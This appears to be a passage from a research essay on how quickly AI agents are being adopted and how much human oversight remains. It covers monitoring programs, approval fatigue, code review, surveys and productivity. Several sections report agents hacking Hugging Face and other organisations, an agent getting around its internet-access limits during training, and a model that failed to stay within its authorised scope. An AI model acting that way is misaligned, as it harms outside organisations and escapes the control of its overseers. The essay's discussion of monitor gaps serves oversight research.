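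A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, even if the ratings are rough. But it's a company's measurement of itself. In a May 2026 outside review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier attempt, a survey of model use, gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. Work records don't rely on people to judge how much AI helps them, but a model that rates other models' work may also make mistakes.

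The index also measures a share of the work, not the pace of research. By the weak-links formula, research would go about 1.35 times as fast if the 26% that Claude leads took no time. The speedup could be larger because AI also helps with the other 74%, but the index alone isn't evidence that Anthropic's research has doubled in speed. *When AI builds itself* acknowledges a bottleneck of this kind. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the constraint once Claude was producing so much code, which Anthropic describes as an example of Amdahl's law.

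Anthropic uses software to check its agents' individual actions. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checks every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions Anthropic analysed that month, or over 20,000 in total. A second program reviews the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of those go to a person.

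A human supervisor therefore sees very few of the actions. This is much like the monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to replace approval of each step. The low block rate could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous or that the program often fails to detect it when they do, and we can't tell which from the published counts.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Even where AI writes most of the code, people still limit how much software is released. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with data on their AI use. It compared developers who adopted each kind of AI tool with similar developers who hadn't, before and after adoption. Commits, the changes developers save to a project, rose by 40% with software that completes lines of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents,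 and by 180% with autonomous agents. According to MIT Sloan, the 180% increase in commits led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

Commit counts may exaggerate the gain, because an agent can split the same work into more commits. The matching also can't rule out that some developers adopted agents just as they were starting a busy project. But both problems would inflate the measured benefit, so they don't explain why the increase in releases was so small.

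Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 means that AI is a poor replacement for the human part. A standard production function shows how much that matters. Let *C* be the amount of coding and *H* the amount of human effort on everything else, with both starting at 1. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here to keep the sums simple, output is

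$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If coding rises by 180%, to 2.8 times its starting level, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise output by only 26%, so coding beyond 2.8 adds little more output. If the human part also rose by 10%, with coding still at 2.8, the total gain would be 36%.

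This gives firms a strong reason to reduce human involvement, as the competition argument predicts, but how far they can do so depends on what the people are doing. A firm can release more by dropping human approval if its developers spend their time approving finished code, but not much more if they spend it deciding what to build or finding out why customers dislike a feature. The study also found a moderate increase in new apps in four large app marketplaces, with no increase in total usage. The main limit may therefore be demand for new apps, which firms can't increase by changing how they supervise agents.

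### Who still reviews the code?

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can read and comment on before the change becomes part of the project. These reviews leave public or company records, so researchers can see whether firms stop reviewing code as AI writes more of it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and co-authors, followed 802 developers at a company that had set a "2x" mandate for their output. AI came to write about 90% of the pull requests. Their number grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a review by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. For every 100 pull requests before the change, this implies the following numbers:

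| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as much code as before, but the amount that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The company kept up by letting changes skip human review rather than by getting reviewers to work faster. Late in the study, it began approving some changes automatically after an AI review.

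The human reviews that remained don't appear to have been a formality. After the mandate, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. Reviewers may have found more to question in them or been short of time. But these figures come from one company, which was under orders to increase output and may have dropped reviews sooner than most would.

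*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. By the end of the study period, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the requests without such traces, the same share as in early 2024. The review rate for requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

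That gap disappears when the researchers weight the results by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a few people who submit a lot of AI-written code. The review rate was below 30% for the study's "fleet operators", whose work shows the most automation. But their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. Some of these people had always worked with little review, and agents let them produce more.

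*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects accepted AI-assisted changes from outsiders, meaning people who don't have ownership of the code, faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. In ordinary open-source work, projects take longer to accept outsiders' changes. Projects also closed most of the AI-assisted requests without any explicit review. The study didn't establish what kinds of tasks these were. If outsiders mainly used AI for small corrections, a quick look may have been enough.

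### When approval becomes a habit

A person can also approve an agent's actions without checking them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a user who checked every request carefully would also approve 97% of them if 97% of the actions were safe.

In a more revealing experiment from the same post, Anthropic had an outside research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replace one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer would. But the decline within sessions is what one would expect if people stop reading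 requests after the first few dozen.

Anthropic replaced the human check with a program that allows most actions but blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. It stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic both designed the program and paid for the comparison. Simon Willison, a software developer, pointed out that the program still misses 11%, but he agrees that it's better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in text that the agent reads.

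Many users had turned off permission requests before Anthropic changed the default. A quarter of interactive sessions started with these requests switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that setting or told the agent to stop asking before it ran commands. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Large business customers initially had to turn it on themselves, though Anthropic planned to change their default too.

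The new default weakens the case that caution explains most of the overhang, at least in programming. Many developers evidently found that the approvals weren't worth the trouble, and changing a setting could give the agent more autonomy without a better model. Competition may have contributed to the new default, since OpenAI's coding agent has a similar automatic mode. Anthropic says that business users of automatic approval submit about 25% more pull requests, which would be an advantage over rivals if the setting caused the increase. But more enthusiastic developers are also more likely to choose the setting, and Anthropic had reason to please annoyed customers even if it had no competitors.

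Users were much more careful with larger decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Another study of Claude Code, reported by Anthropic in June 2026, found a similar pattern across about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people. According to sensemaker's *coding agents reward expertise*, users in a typical session made about 70% of the planning decisions, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. People were giving up control over individual steps much faster than control over goals.

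### Pauses after the 2026 incidents

The laboratories compete hard and use agents more than almost anyone, so if the competition argument is right, they should be among the last to hold agents back. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) describes the talk of a slowdown that followed the Hugging Face attack.

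OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some work. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training, and the company paused most other work in which its most capable models use software tools. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

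These decisions are good evidence that laboratories sometimes resist competitive pressure. They accepted delays and, in one case, gave up a product, although much of the damage had fallen on other organisations. Lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers' trust can make such harm expensive for the firm that causes it, and staff may also have been alarmed for reasons unrelated to profit.

The summer pauses lasted only weeks, however, and both companies had had incidents, so neither paused alone. In June, Anthropic had called for a worldwide mechanism to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI and verify that everyone complied. According to The Next Web, it argued that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who was ahead. The summer pauses also applied mainly to training and testing, and customers could keep using the agents they already had. Anthropic made automatic approval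 the default in Claude Code in the same month that it announced the pause in its riskier training.

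## Surveys and economic statistics: how far agents have spread

A supplier's usage records cover only people who already use its agents, so researchers have to survey firms in general to learn how many use none. The argument that low adoption counts against rapid progress rests mostly on such surveys. Official surveys cover AI as a whole, without separating agents from tools. Surveys that cover agents specifically come mainly from consultancies and trade publications.

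### The US Census Bureau's survey

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million US businesses, excluding farms and firms with no employees. The Census Bureau splits the sample into six panels and asks each business to respond once every 12 weeks for a year, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). Only about 10% respond, but that still gave the researchers about 117,000 businesses last winter. The results will be biased if firms that use AI are more or less likely than others to respond.

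Until autumn 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. A bakery that used a chatbot to write job advertisements could truthfully say no. By this measure, about 9% of firms were using AI in mid-2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", and the figure was 17.3%.

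Most of that jump must come from the wording, but nobody can say exactly how much. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* records that a government shutdown stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November, which left a gap just before the change. The effect also differed by industry, according to a comparison by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. In Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, a Census economist is reported as saying that he or she had opposed the change because it meant restarting the series.

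Adoption has risen fairly steadily under the new wording. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's table of the Census results, gives these figures for all US firms with employees:

| Two weeks ending | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| 8 February 2026 | 17.5% |
| 3 May 2026 | 19.5% |
| 26 July 2026 | 21.8% |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |

The share of firms using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points in under 11 months, a relative increase of about 42%. Comparing only November and February would have shown almost no growth.

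Commentators had made a similar mistake shortly before. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* pointed to a sharp fall in AI use at the largest firms in late 2025 and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Under the new question wording, use at firms with at least 250 employees then rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Figures from the old and new wordings aren't comparable, so the later rise doesn't prove that the earlier fall was an error, but it does show that a few months of flat or falling figures are a poor guide to the next year.

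The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, after the president ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The form now uses the term "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", as Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. In the first results after the change, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The "no" share fell by 3.9 points. The "yes" share fell by 0.4 points to 24.2%, then was 25.0% in the next survey. The new name may have confused some firms, but it seems to have had little effect on the share that say they use AI.

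### Which firms, and for what

Large firms use AI much more than small ones. In Willison's averages of the six surveys up to October 2026, the rate was 40.7% at firms with at least 250 employees, 27.9% at those with 50 to 99, and 21.1% at those with five to nine. It was slightly higher, at 23.3%, for firms with one to four employees. Use differs even more by sector. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the rate in spring 2026 was 39.7% in information, which includes software and publishing, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail.

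Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of workers at firms that use it is higher than the share of firms. In the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI, and they employed 32% of workers. People can make adoption look higher or lower by choosing which figure to cite. The share of workers is the better guide to how much of the economy AI could affect, though it counts every worker at a firm even if only a few of them use a chatbot.

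The same survey asked how AI affected workers' tasks, which is its closest measure of the shift from tools to agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66% of the firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks. So at most 34% of them, or about 6% of all firms, had replaced any task with AI. Of the firms that did replace tasks, 71% replaced only a small number, so at most about 2% of US firms had AI doing more than a small number of tasks that people used to do.

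That 2% is only a rough proxy for agent use. It may include tasks where an employee still approves the AI's result, and it misses agents doing work that nobody did before. The survey answers are also nearly a year old. Still, 2% is far below the 18% that used AI at all, which suggests that most adoption was of AI tools rather than agents.

### Europe and other countries

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The rate was about 17% at small firms, 30% at medium-sized ones and 55% at firms with at least 250 employees. In the information and communication sector, it was over 60%. Large European firms appear to be ahead of large American ones, but Eurostat asks about a list of specific technologies and sets no two-week limit, so more firms can answer yes. One item on its list covers software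 that automates workflows or assists with decisions, so it doesn't distinguish agents from tools.

Central banks helped run a survey that put similar questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of the firms used AI. The rates were 78% in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia, according to *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT.

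For the same winter, a Census Bureau survey put AI use at American firms at 18%, while a survey of executives put it at 78%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) argues that such gaps come mostly from differences in measurement. The Census Bureau asks one question about the past two weeks, while the executive survey asked about several kinds of AI, such as text generation and data processing. A list reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget. Employees may also use AI at firms that haven't adopted it. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that about 41% of people used generative AI in their work in November 2025.

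High adoption can also come with low intensity, to use the terms from the parcel-company example. Adoption was high among the executives in the four-country survey, but they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week.

### Surveys that ask about agents

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). It defined agents as AI systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", which is close to the definition used here but doesn't rule out a person approving each step. Among respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share rose from 21% to 22%.

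A 13-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance when almost 600 respondents came from large organisations. But McKinsey's respondents aren't a random sample of the world's firms, and people interested in AI are probably more willing to answer a survey about it. The growth among large firms is therefore more reliable than the 40% figure.

A firm can also count as scaling agents if it does so in only one part of its business. A bank could qualify by using an agent to reset passwords in every branch, even if it used agents for nothing else. No more than about 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single business function, such as IT or marketing.

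The widening gap between large and small firms fits the threshold model, because a large firm can spread the cost of connecting an agent to its records over more work, as AT&T did with its switches in big cities. The gap fits less well with a simple version of the competition argument, in which small firms must copy larger rivals or lose business. Small firms may not feel that pressure yet, or they may compete mainly with one another.

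Deloitte, another consultancy, surveyed 501 American managers and executives between April and June 2026. It found 42% still testing agents or running a few, 43% extending them to more parts of the business and 15% with many agents working together across the organisation. The survey covered only organisations already at least piloting agents, and only people involved in that effort, so the 15% is not a share of all firms.

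Deloitte's respondents gave reasons that fit the history of electric motors and telephone switches. Only 21% said their business processes were ready for agents. Many firms were adding agents to existing processes instead of redesigning them. An AI architect at a healthcare company said redesign was too expensive, because only adding agents to existing processes could show a return within three to six months. About 70% named problems with data, with trusting and governing agents, or with the cost of integration.

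Far fewer small firms report using agents than using AI of any kind. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small-business owners, and 86% said they used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 86% of those AI users used chatbots, but only 18% used agents.

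A survey for the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation came closest to measuring autonomy. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that half of workers at small businesses used AI in their jobs, and 6% of those users, or about 3% of all small-business workers, automated workflows "with minimal human involvement".

### Permission to act without review

The trade publication VentureBeat asks firms whether they let agents act without approval. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said they let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or were building systems to allow it within a year. In August the figure was 56% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

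The 56% combines two groups. About 32% already allowed such changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were only working toward it. The apparent sharp turn away from autonomy could therefore partly reflect firms that dropped their plans in August, which would lower the total without taking any permission away from an agent.

The samples are also small. About 118 of the August survey's 140 respondents worked at organisations with autonomous agents, so the 56% would have a margin of error of about 9 points even in a random sample. The respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and July's respondents were a different group. August's group included more people with the final say over AI purchases, but the share also fell among those people, from 88% to 61%, so this difference between the groups can't explain the whole drop.

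Firms had reasons to hesitate. Among those that test their AI before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. News also broke in July that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The survey had no question about why people had changed their minds, so either explanation is a guess. If the fall is real, it matches what the break-even rule predicts when managers expect errors to cost more.

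### How 89% and 15% can both be true

In McKinsey's report, 89% of respondents work for organisations that regularly use AI of any kind in at least one business function. This figure is easy to mistake for the share of firms using agents. The table lists it beside the other results.

| Source | Who answered | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | People at organisations of all sizes, 97 countries | Regular use of any AI in at least one function | 89% |
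| Tinkoff and colleagues | The same survey, organisations with over $1 billion in revenue | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
| Plumb | People at organisations with autonomous agents | Some changes to live systems already allowed without review | 32% |
| Kent Applied, from Census data | US firms with employees | Any AI use in the past two weeks (to 4 October) | 24.6% |
| The Tribune | US small-business owners who use AI | Use of agents | 18% |
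| Deloitte | US leaders at organisations at least piloting agents | Many agents working together at scale | 15% |
| MH&L | US small-business workers who use AI | Workflows automated with minimal human involvement | 6% |

The percentages can't be compared directly unless they describe the same population. Deloitte's 15%, for example, is a share of only those organisations that have agents. In McKinsey's survey, 57% of respondents at large organisations reported piloting or scaling agents. If Deloitte's 15% applied to those organisations, about 9% of all large organisations would have reached coordinated use at scale. This is only a rough conversion, because the two surveys covered different countries and used different questions.

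Estimates of AI use among American small businesses depend as much on who answers as on what is asked. The Census Bureau's estimate is between 21% and 24%. A Chamber of Commerce survey found 66%, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026), and PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 74% use it at least occasionally. Goldman Sachs's figure is 86%, but it comes from owners who had signed up for business training. An owner who uses a chatbot about once a month could count as an occasional user in the PYMNTS survey, but would answer no to the Census Bureau if they had last used it more than two weeks ago.

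The organisations that run these surveys also have interests in the results. McKinsey and Deloitte sell advice on AI, so they gain if clients believe that rivals are moving fast and that most firms struggle without help, and both claims appear in their reports. Ramp, whose spending records put AI use at 46.6% of businesses, sells payment cards and expense software to the kind of firm that buys a lot of other software. This doesn't make the figures false, but it is a reason to give more weight to the Census series on how many firms use AI, and to use the consultancies' surveys mainly for changes from year to year.

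Firms have forecast their own adoption of AI well. In the winter of 2025–26, Census answers implied that 22% of firms would be using AI within six months, and the figure in July was just under 22%. Firms have been much worse at forecasting the consequences. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported in 2026 that it had. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) reports that 61% of leaders expect most of their agents to be largely autonomous within four years. Given this record, that figure is better evidence of leaders' intentions than of what will happen.

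### Profits

If agents are worth having, they should eventually raise someone's profits. Agents spread quickly among large firms between McKinsey's 2025 and 2026 surveys, but the share of respondents who said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit went from 39% (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) to 37%. In both years, only about 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its value significant.

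Agents may not yet do much, but strong competition would also keep adopters' profits from rising even if agents cut costs. Suppose that ten accounting firms each use agents to cut the cost of a tax return by $20, and competition then forces all ten to lower their price by $20. Their profits stay the same, but a firm that kept its old method would earn $20 less on every return. It would therefore face severe pressure to adopt agents even though no adopter reports a gain. McKinsey's respondents did report lower costs in particular functions, most often supply-chain management, which is consistent with this explanation. Testing it would require checking whether prices fell and whether firms without agents earned less.

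Small-business surveys find that AI users are doing better. PYMNTS reports that 57% of businesses whose revenue grew in 2025 used AI frequently, compared with 29% of those whose revenue stayed flat. The Census researchers also found that firms using AI in more ways performed better commercially. Selection pressure would produce this pattern, but so would thriving firms having more money and time to try new software. Neither result concerns agents in particular. Businesses also face some pressure against automation. In the PYMNTS survey, 23% of small businesses said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work.

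### AI companies' revenue and investment

Revenue shows what customers pay for, not just what they say they use. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and Axios reported in late September that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Reports in mid-August had put OpenAI's at just over $40 billion, and the rise over seven weeks is so large that the two OpenAI figures may not measure the same thing.

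Annualised revenue usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. A company that took in $5 billion in July would report $60 billion, even if it had taken in only $30 billion over the previous 12 months. Adding up different companies' revenue can also count the same money twice, because a firm that sells a coding agent may pay much of its revenue to the company whose model it uses.

With agents, revenue reflects how heavily customers use AI more than how many customers there are. Suppliers charge many business customers by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and agents use far more tokens than chatbots. Revenue could therefore grow several times over with no new customers if existing ones moved from chatbots to agents. McKinsey's Michael Chui writes that the number of tokens firms use has grown faster than the price per token has fallen, and a fifth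 of respondents said that running costs had limited their use of AI. Revenue also rises when an inefficient agent takes 200 steps to do a 20-step job, and a bill for tokens doesn't record whether anyone approved the steps.

Investment is a less direct measure of use. In the spring of 2026, five large cloud companies were on course to spend more than $650 billion on data centres and other capital that year, according to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026). JPMorgan Chase had estimated that AI would need to bring in about $650 billion a year to make the industry's spending to 2030 worthwhile, and Mint put revenue at the turn of the year at about $50 billion. If the reports about OpenAI and Anthropic are right, those two alone had reached roughly a fifth of the target by autumn. Investors evidently expect much more use of AI,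 but they would build the same data centres for billions of people using chatbots as for millions of agents. Investors can also commit a great deal of money and be wrong about how soon customers will come, as they were with railways in the 1840s.

### Productivity

If agents were doing a large share of the economy's work, output per hour should rise quickly. But about nine in ten executives in the four-country survey reported that AI had had no effect on productivity at their own firms over the past three years. The executives surveyed expected AI to add 1.4% in total over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. Productivity growth varies by more than that from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI.

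Some economists nevertheless think that American productivity statistics already reflect a boost from AI. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review from April 2026, Imas notes that Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economic adviser, had come to agree with Erik Brynjolfsson on this. Imas adds that it was too early for agents such as Claude Code to appear in the statistics. If he is right, any boost up to that point came from tools rather than agents.

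Even later, it will be hard to use national figures to distinguish agents that take over tasks from tools that speed up workers. The weak-links formula implies that agents that took over a few percent of tasks would add too little to yearly growth to stand out, and tools that made everyone slightly faster would have the same effect. Productivity statistics could rule out a claim that agents already do a quarter of the economy's work, since output per worker would then be about a third higher, but we can't use them to distinguish a share of 0.1% from one of 1%.

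### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment records may give an earlier signal, because a firm can stop hiring long before its output changes. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, which processes payrolls for millions of Americans. They compared workers of different ages in jobs that AI could affect a lot, such as software development and customer service, with workers in jobs it could affect little. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to the rest, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. Older workers in the same jobs showed no such decline. In the researchers' August 2026 update, the gap for young workers was 19%, although they found no widespread displacement.

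The decline was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and was largely absent where they use it to help with tasks. We would expect this pattern if handing work over to AI, rather than just using it, reduces employment. But the gap began to open around the time ChatGPT appeared, when there were hardly any useful agents. A senior programmer with a chatbot may need fewer juniors even if she checks every line it writes. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. Comparing workers within the same firm accounts for some of this, but not for firms that hired fewer beginners to save money.

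Broader data show much smaller effects on the labor market. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet spread, and that the change had started before ChatGPT's release. The Danish records mentioned earlier ruled out average effects on pay or hours above 2%. The Census researchers found AI-related job cuts at 2% of firms, and in Goldman Sachs's survey 84% of the owners using AI reported no change in their workforce.

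These findings don't rule out a real loss for young people. Workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so even a large fall in their employment barely changes a national average. Surveys of job cuts also miss people firms never hired. In the PYMNTS survey, small businesses were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off.

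The payroll records don't show whether an employer used an agent, a chatbot or neither. Researchers could learn more by linking them to Census Bureau survey data on which firms let AI take over tasks. If agents are reducing the hiring of beginners, the decline should occur mainly at those firms, and it should be larger after they remove a human approval step than after they first buy AI.

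## Tests that would tell rapid adoption from slow diffusion

To test the two accounts, both sides have to say beforehand what they expect, on which measure and by what date.

### Three hypotheses that could fail

The share of firms that use AI is a weak test, because Narayanan and Kapoor's slow view is consistent with a high share as long as people use AI for only a little of their work. Two other measures separate the views better. The first is the share of US working hours in which people get help from generative AI. According to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, expected this to be 4% in 2025. The second is the share of US firms where AI does more than a small number of tasks that people used to do, with no person approving each result. Last winter's Census answers imply that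 this share was at most 2%.

With these measures, the rival views can be written as predictions for the end of 2029:

| | Rapid handover | Slow diffusion | Rapid tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours with help from AI | over 20% | under 10% | over 20% |
| Firms that have handed over tasks without approval | over 20% | under 5% | under 5% |

The exact cut-offs are arbitrary, but they are deliberately set apart so that results in between are inconclusive. AI helping with 15% of working hours at the end of 2029, for example, should not count as a win for either side.

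In the "rapid tools" case, firms adopt AI quickly but limit its autonomy. This would refute both slow diffusion and the claim that industry hands work over to agents by 2029. It would not refute Gwern's weaker claim that the pressure toward agents will always be there, because that claim sets no deadline.

None of the three hypotheses mentions competition, so the claim about selection needs a separate prediction that firms dropping the human step will gain market share from otherwise similar firms that keep it.

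### What each hypothesis predicts

The first row of the table uses log-odds, which are ln(*x*/(1−*x*)) when *x* is the share of firms that have adopted. On an S-shaped adoption curve that ends at 100%, log-odds rise by the same amount every year.

| Observation | Rapid handover | Slow diffusion | Rapid tools | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rise in the log-odds of firms using AI | 0.4 or more | Any value, if use stays light | 0.4 or more | Adoption only |
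| Delay between a capability appearing and its routine use | Shrinks with each model generation | Stays about the same | Shrinks for advice but not for action | Adoption only |
| Lagging firms and sectors | Follow the leaders within a few years | Level off well below them | Follow them in using tools, not agents | Adoption only |
| Intensity of use at adopting firms | Rises fast | Rises slowly | Rises fast | Adoption only |
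| Length of work between human decisions | Rises in most industries | Rises mainly in software | Rises mainly in software | Adoption of agents, but not its cause |
| Market share, entry and exit | Firms that drop approval gain, if competition is the cause | Little difference | AI users gain whether or not they keep approval | Selection |
| How often firms reverse a deployment | Rarely, or briefly | Often and for long | Often for agents, rarely for tools | Adoption, or selection if researchers also track sales |

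The prediction about delays comes from what *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the "diffusion crux", a dispute over whether very capable AI could solve its own deployment problems. If it could, better models should shorten the delays.

For a job such as settling insurance claims, researchers could start recording now when a model first passes a realistic test and when a tenth of insurers use it routinely. Delays of 30, 20 and then 12 months for successive generations of models would count heavily against the view that diffusion is slow. But if a capability appeared only a year ago, any delay that has already ended must be under a year. Researchers therefore have to include jobs that haven't yet reached routine use, or delays will seem to shrink even if they are constant.

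### Extending the adoption curves

Log-odds are zero when half of all firms use a technology. The time left until then is the distance still to go divided by the yearly rise. The Census share of firms using AI went from 18% to 22% in eight months, which is a yearly rise of

$$\frac{\ln\frac{0.22}{0.78}-\ln\frac{0.18}{0.82}}{8/12}\approx 0.376$$

At 22% the log-odds are −1.266, so the share would reach 50% in 1.266/0.376, or about 3.4 years. The share of McKinsey's large organisations that were scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, an increase of 0.59 in log-odds. At that pace, it would reach 50% in about 0.7 years. The share among its smaller organisations rose only from 21% to 22%, and at that pace would take about 21 years to reach 50%.

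Survey error can change these figures a great deal, which is one reason they are not forecasts. If each Census figure could be wrong by one percentage point, the true rise might be from 19% to 21% or from 17% to 23%, and the wait could be anywhere from about two to seven years. If McKinsey had a random sample with about 600 respondents from large organisations each year, its 0.59 would have a margin of error of about 0.24, and the wait would be between six and 14 months. For the smaller organisations, a yearly rise of about 0.26 is consistent with the data, and would take them to 50% in five years instead of 21 years.

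The choice of dates matters even more. The Census share would take another 26 years to reach 50% at its pace between November 2025 and February 2026, but only 1.7 years at its pace from February to October. At its pace over the whole period, it would take 2.2 years, reaching 50% around the end of 2028.

The result also depends on the shape of the curve. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) fits the adoption of technologies with a Gompertz curve, which slows down earlier than the usual S-curve, and finds that language models have spread faster than the other technologies it compares. A Gompertz curve through the Census figures for November and October reaches 50% in 2.8 years, not much later than the S-curve, but takes about ten years to reach 90%, compared with six to seven for the S-curve.

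Adoption may also level off, as it did for hybrid corn in the dry western Plains. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) puts a ceiling on the share of tasks that AI can take over, because some tasks need physical work, social judgement or a human who is required by law. A curve with a ceiling of 40% of firms fits the same two Census figures as well as one that ends at 100%. The two curves predict 31% and 35% for October 2027, a difference that might be too small to detect in a noisy survey. For October 2028, they predict 36% and 47%.

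Survey results differ much less on the speed of adoption than on its level. Allen reports that the share of firms using AI, under the old Census wording, grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. Klement, in *High hopes*, reports that the share among British firms rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% in January 2026. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) says that 40% of American employees used AI at work, up from 20% two years before. The Tribune reports that use among small-business owners in a Goldman Sachs survey rose from 77% to 86% in a year.

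| Who | Change in share using AI | Yearly rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, old Census wording | up 68% in a year | 0.56 |
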